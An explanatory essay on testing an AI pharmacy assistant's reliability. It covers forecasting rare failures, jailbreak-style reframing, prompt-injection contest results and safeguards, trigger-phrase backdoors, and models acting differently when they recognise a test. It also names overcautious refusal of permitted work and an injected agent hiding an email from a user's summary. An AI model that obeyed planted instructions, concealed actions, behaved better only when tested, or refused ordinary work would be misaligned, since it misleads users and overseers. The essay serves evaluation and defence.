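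Counting messages by kind helps the pharmacy deal with distribution shift. If the assistant has answered 300 messages of one kind without a mistake, the pharmacy can rule out a failure rate above 1% for that kind, and it can send kinds with fewer tests to a pharmacist. It can also track each kind's share of the total. If one kind grows from 1% to 5% of messages, the pharmacy will receive 1,000 of them a month instead of 200, which is hard to miss. But this works only for kinds that somebody has thought to count.

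The assistant's own confidence is a weak warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues found that it often separated successes from failures poorly, even on standard tasks. Reasoning can make the problem harder to see. The models in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study took a definite position more often when they reasoned. In 57% of the 240 failures the researchers read, the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty before the model supported the false claim. A pharmacy that can see the reasoning could search it for doubts, but the researchers didn't count doubts in successful replies, so their results don't show how many false alarms this would cause.

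High attention to a false claim inside the model may also be a warning sign. In nine of Nguyen and Salim's ten models, this attention was higher on average when the model failed to acknowledge that the user believed the claim. Reducing it in Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, so it was at least part of the cause in that model. The other models improved little or not at all. Nguyen and Salim didn't test how well attention would identify individual failures.

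Another approach is to have the assistant answer the same message several times and flag any disagreement, but this will miss many errors. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries. Rewording the message before asking again is more promising, because a model that failed one prompt usually succeeded on close variants of it. If the assistant warns against the tablets in one wording and approves them in another, a pharmacist should review the message.

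A second model is only a partly independent check, because different models tended to fail on the same prompt within a family of variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Two models that agree may therefore both be wrong.

The pharmacy can test any of these checks on a set of messages that includes some it knows are unusual, such as altered questions, false assumptions and real messages from people still learning English. It can then count how many of the assistant's misreadings the check flags and how many correct replies it flags by mistake. It should count these separately for each kind of message, because a check that catches every message in Polish may catch none of the altered questions.

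## What do deliberately hostile inputs show about understanding?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen to make the system fail. Customers who confuse the pharmacy's assistant usually do so by accident, but someone who wants it to fail can keep trying until something works. For example, a seller might want it to recommend his painkiller to everybody, or a person might want more tablets than the pharmacy should supply.

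### From the average to the worst case

The pharmacy's failure rate is an average over the messages customers send. If f(x) is the chance that the assistant fails on message x, then

average-case failure rate = Σ (frequency of x) × f(x),

worst-case failure rate = the largest f(x) among the messages an adversary could send.

The second formula has no frequencies, because the adversary decides what to send.

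If the assistant fails on one message in 10,000, the pharmacy's 20,000 questions a month will produce about two failures. But an adversary who makes 50,000 independent attempts, each with the same one-in-10,000 chance of working, has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^50,000). He reaches even odds after about 6,900 attempts, which a program can make automatically. He can then reuse any input that worked. If that input works half the time and he puts it where the assistant will read it in 1,000 conversations, about 500 of them will go wrong.

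Rabanser and colleagues explicitly left attacks out of their reliability scores, which cover natural variation and accidental faults. An agent could do well on every score and still be easy to attack.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how often a message causes a failure. A model might handle a message safely in 99 runs and fail in the hundredth, so a tester who sends the message once will probably record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a message's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. The researchers measure p for every test message and use the highest values to forecast what a much larger number of messages would produce.

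The forecast relies on a regularity in how the highest p grows with the number of messages, n:

−ln(highest p among n messages) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. Suppose the worst of 100 messages has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 16,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.7, so ten times as many messages multiply it by 0.7. Multiplying by 0.7 again gives 6.8 for the worst of 10,000 messages, or a p of about one in 870. For the worst of 100,000, it gives about one in 110. In practice, the researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest values in the test. They chose this formula because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts it for many kinds of data.

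To check the method, researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and measured how likely several older Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is still a wide margin, since the actual risk could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low, which made up 34% of the method's forecasts across all settings, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

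The same measurements give the chance of at least one failure when each of n messages gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ).

The calculation for 50,000 tries is the special case in which every message has the same chance, p, of working. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one message working can be high even when no single message is likely to work.

To use the method, the pharmacy could run each test message a few hundred times and have software count the replies that approve taking ibuprofen with apixaban. Estimating very small probabilities would take far more runs, unless the supplier can read them directly from the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate them, and those estimates could be used as inputs for such forecasts.

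However, the forecasts depend on future messages resembling the test messages. They apply to an adversary who keeps sending the same sort of message, but not to one who reads each reply and improves the next attempt.

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes text unrelated to the request changes the answer. Extra spaces, for example, changed the medical advice some older models gave. An adversary can use software to try thousands of additions and keep the ones that shift the answer the way they want. The resulting text may look like gibberish, because the software checks only its effect on the answer.

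A second kind of failure occurs when someone reframes a request to hide its purpose. A person who wants to misuse a medicine might claim to be a nurse, or say that the question is for a novel. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, says that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Opus 5 is itself vulnerable to requests framed as fiction or role play, according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust.

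A model can refuse more malicious requests because it is more cautious, without being better at recognising their purpose. For its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tested coding agents on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused 92% of the malicious requests, compared with 77% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it also helped with only 92% of the permitted ones, down from 97%, so some of the change was greater caution. Mythos 5 refused 90% of the malicious requests and helped with nearly all the permitted ones, so it was better than Sonnet 5 at distinguishing malicious requests from permitted ones.

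The third kind is prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions in a document, email or web page as if its user had written them. The pharmacy's assistant receives the customer's question, the prescription record and the product reviews as one sequence of tokens. If it follows an instruction in a review to recommend a certain brand, it has failed to recognise that a stranger wrote the instruction and has no say in what this customer should take.

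### How often prompt injection works

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A compromised agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

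Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

Some later models resist these attacks much better. The table compares an attacker's chance of success on one try and on several. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the figures for the first two models come from a benchmark that reuses attacks from these contests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes an earlier Gray Swan test.

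| Model | One try | Several tries | Several tries, if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |

Real attackers gain a lot from repeated attempts, though less than the search calculation predicts, probably because a model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and far fewer in others. The pharmacy therefore has to measure the risk from repeated attempts rather than calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt.

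Developers also add safeguards outside the model, such as probes that look for injected instructions. Anthropic measured their effect in three settings. Attackers had 200 tries per scenario in coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen), and 10 in a web browser. These are the results for two models that reasoned before acting:

| Setting | Model | Successful tries, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with any success, without → with safeguards |
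|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, only 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 in coding succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying got through in 7 of the 40 scenarios. The safeguards stopped every attack in the browser but made much less difference elsewhere. Mythos 5 resisted attacks well in two settings and badly in the third. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a coding environment, while in computer use the chance of a breach was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the chance of a breach by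 the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

Opus 5 also had no failures in the 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the usual sampling bound, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be open to the same attackers. According to the same article, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that preventing it is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures clearly support his point about specific cases. A reader replied that a different kind of model, which doesn't mix trusted and untrusted text in one stream, might do better.

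Weaker models are still easy to attack. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models it tested. Attacks also made models worse at the user's own task, with GPT-4o-mini's success rate falling from 77.5% to 62.6%. Resisting attacks can also make a model less useful. People who tried Sonnet 5 before its release complained that it was oversensitive to suspected injections. A pharmacy assistant with this fault might refuse to read a leaflet that a customer pasted into the chat.

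### What happens to the evidence

When an attacker conceals the attack, the user sees no sign of it. For example, a customer sees a polite, relevant reply that correctly paraphrases her request, while the order contains something other than what she asked for.

Behavioural tests lose value when their items leak into training data. If a system has memorised the answers to a share m of the items and gets a share a of the others right, its score is m + (1 − m) × a. With 30% memorised, a system that would get 60% of new items right scores 72%. Memorised answers can also hide a failure to understand, as the altered riddles showed. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but kept most of the successful attacks private. Anthropic says its alignment tests generally don't reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training, but outsiders can't easily check this for any closed model.

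A developer can also tune a system to a test without leaking any answers, by adjusting it until the known attacks fail. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who adapted to each defence easily got past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. Anthropic is retiring one older benchmark because its models have scored near the maximum for several releases. Gray Swan has responded by repeating the contest with new attacks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

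Fresh items don't help if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose an assistant detects 80% of test conversations, and fails in 0.1% of those and 1% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.28%. Its failure rate with customers is close to 1%, because it rarely classifies their conversations as tests.

Models recognise tests, and the share of cases in which this seems to affect their choices is rising. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic evaluation of misalignment and misuse. A model can also recognise a test without writing so, which is why Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge model score whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that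 the judge scored awareness as having done so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such estimates, nobody can correct the measured failure rates as in the example above.

Hostile inputs can also make an attributed goal stop predicting a model's behavior. Smith and colleagues discuss models that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared. Assuming that such a model aims to help the user correctly predicts its replies until somebody types the phrase. The 2026 browser results show a similar failure in Mythos 5, which nobody had trained to misbehave. The assumption that it wants to do what its user asks predicted nearly everything it did under attack in coding, but failed in almost 30% of the attempts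 in a browser. A pharmacy that has tested an attribution only on honest customers has little reason to trust it once a stranger can write to the assistant.

### No understanding, or an ability that people can exploit?

Someone who sends money to a thief because of a forged bank letter has understood the letter but is wrong about who wrote it. Given that mistake, her action makes sense. A system that obeys a planted instruction may likewise understand its users but be deceived. Or its earlier good behaviour may never have depended on understanding, since an assistant that simply follows the most prominent instruction would also behave well as long as only its users gave it instructions.

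The three kinds of failure suggest different things about understanding. When gibberish changes an answer, the comparison with the bank's customer doesn't work, because gibberish gives nobody a reason to believe anything false. Such failures suggest that the answer depended on something other than what the customer meant. A false claim to be a nurse might fool a good pharmacist too, particularly in a typed chat, so an assistant that accepts it may only lack evidence. But Smith and colleagues point out that models vary widely in whether they refuse requests by reasoning about them or by reacting to a learned trigger. If a model refuses only when certain words appear, a user can get past the refusal by changing the words, without deceiving the model about anything.

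Prompt injection gives mixed evidence about understanding. To hide the right email and still write a convincing summary, an agent has to interpret the attacker's instruction correctly, and it usually has to work out what the user expects to see. Such an agent seems able to interpret language, but it fails to judge whose wishes count. The uneven results across settings suggest that some models have learned this judgment as a set of narrow habits.

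The pharmacy could test this more directly by copying a conversation just after the assistant has read a hostile review. In one copy, it would ask the assistant who wrote the instruction, and in the other it would let the assistant continue. If the assistant names the customer, it has mistaken the source, like the woman with the forged letter. If it names the reviewer but obeys him in the other copy, it has the information and doesn't use it. The pharmacy could then clearly label the review as a stranger's words. If the assistant stops obeying, that suggests it had been deceived. If it still obeys, or if a meaningless string works as well as a plausible lie, that suggests it never tracked whose wishes counted. Researchers could also give the same material to people working as assistants. If the same attacks fooled them, the failures would be much weaker evidence against the model.

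One successful attack can't establish whether a system understands, because it shows only that a failing input exists. A low attack success rate doesn't prove understanding either, since a filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction would also produce a low rate.

### Which adversary?

Without a description of the attacker, "The assistant resists prompt injection" is as empty a claim as "Our assistant understands our customers." Whether the assistant resists an attack depends on what text the attacker controls, what they know, how many tries they get, whether they see the results, and what they want to achieve.

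Dziemian and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A seller who plants text in a review knows neither what the next customer will ask nor how the pharmacy's software works, so the results probably overstate the seller's chances. But the attackers in the study had only one turn, so the results may understate the chances of someone who chats with the assistant and can adapt to its replies. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make a real attacker easier to detect. If the pharmacy blocks an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with a one in 10,000 chance per try has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding before the block, though he can open more accounts.

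A usable claim might be that a person who can edit one product review, can't see the conversation and gets 15 tries will change a customer's order in at most 1% of scenarios. The pharmacy can test this claim and can tell when it no longer applies. If the pharmacy starts letting sellers upload their own leaflets, for example, sellers will control more text than the claim covers, so the pharmacy has to test again even if the model and the customers haven't changed.
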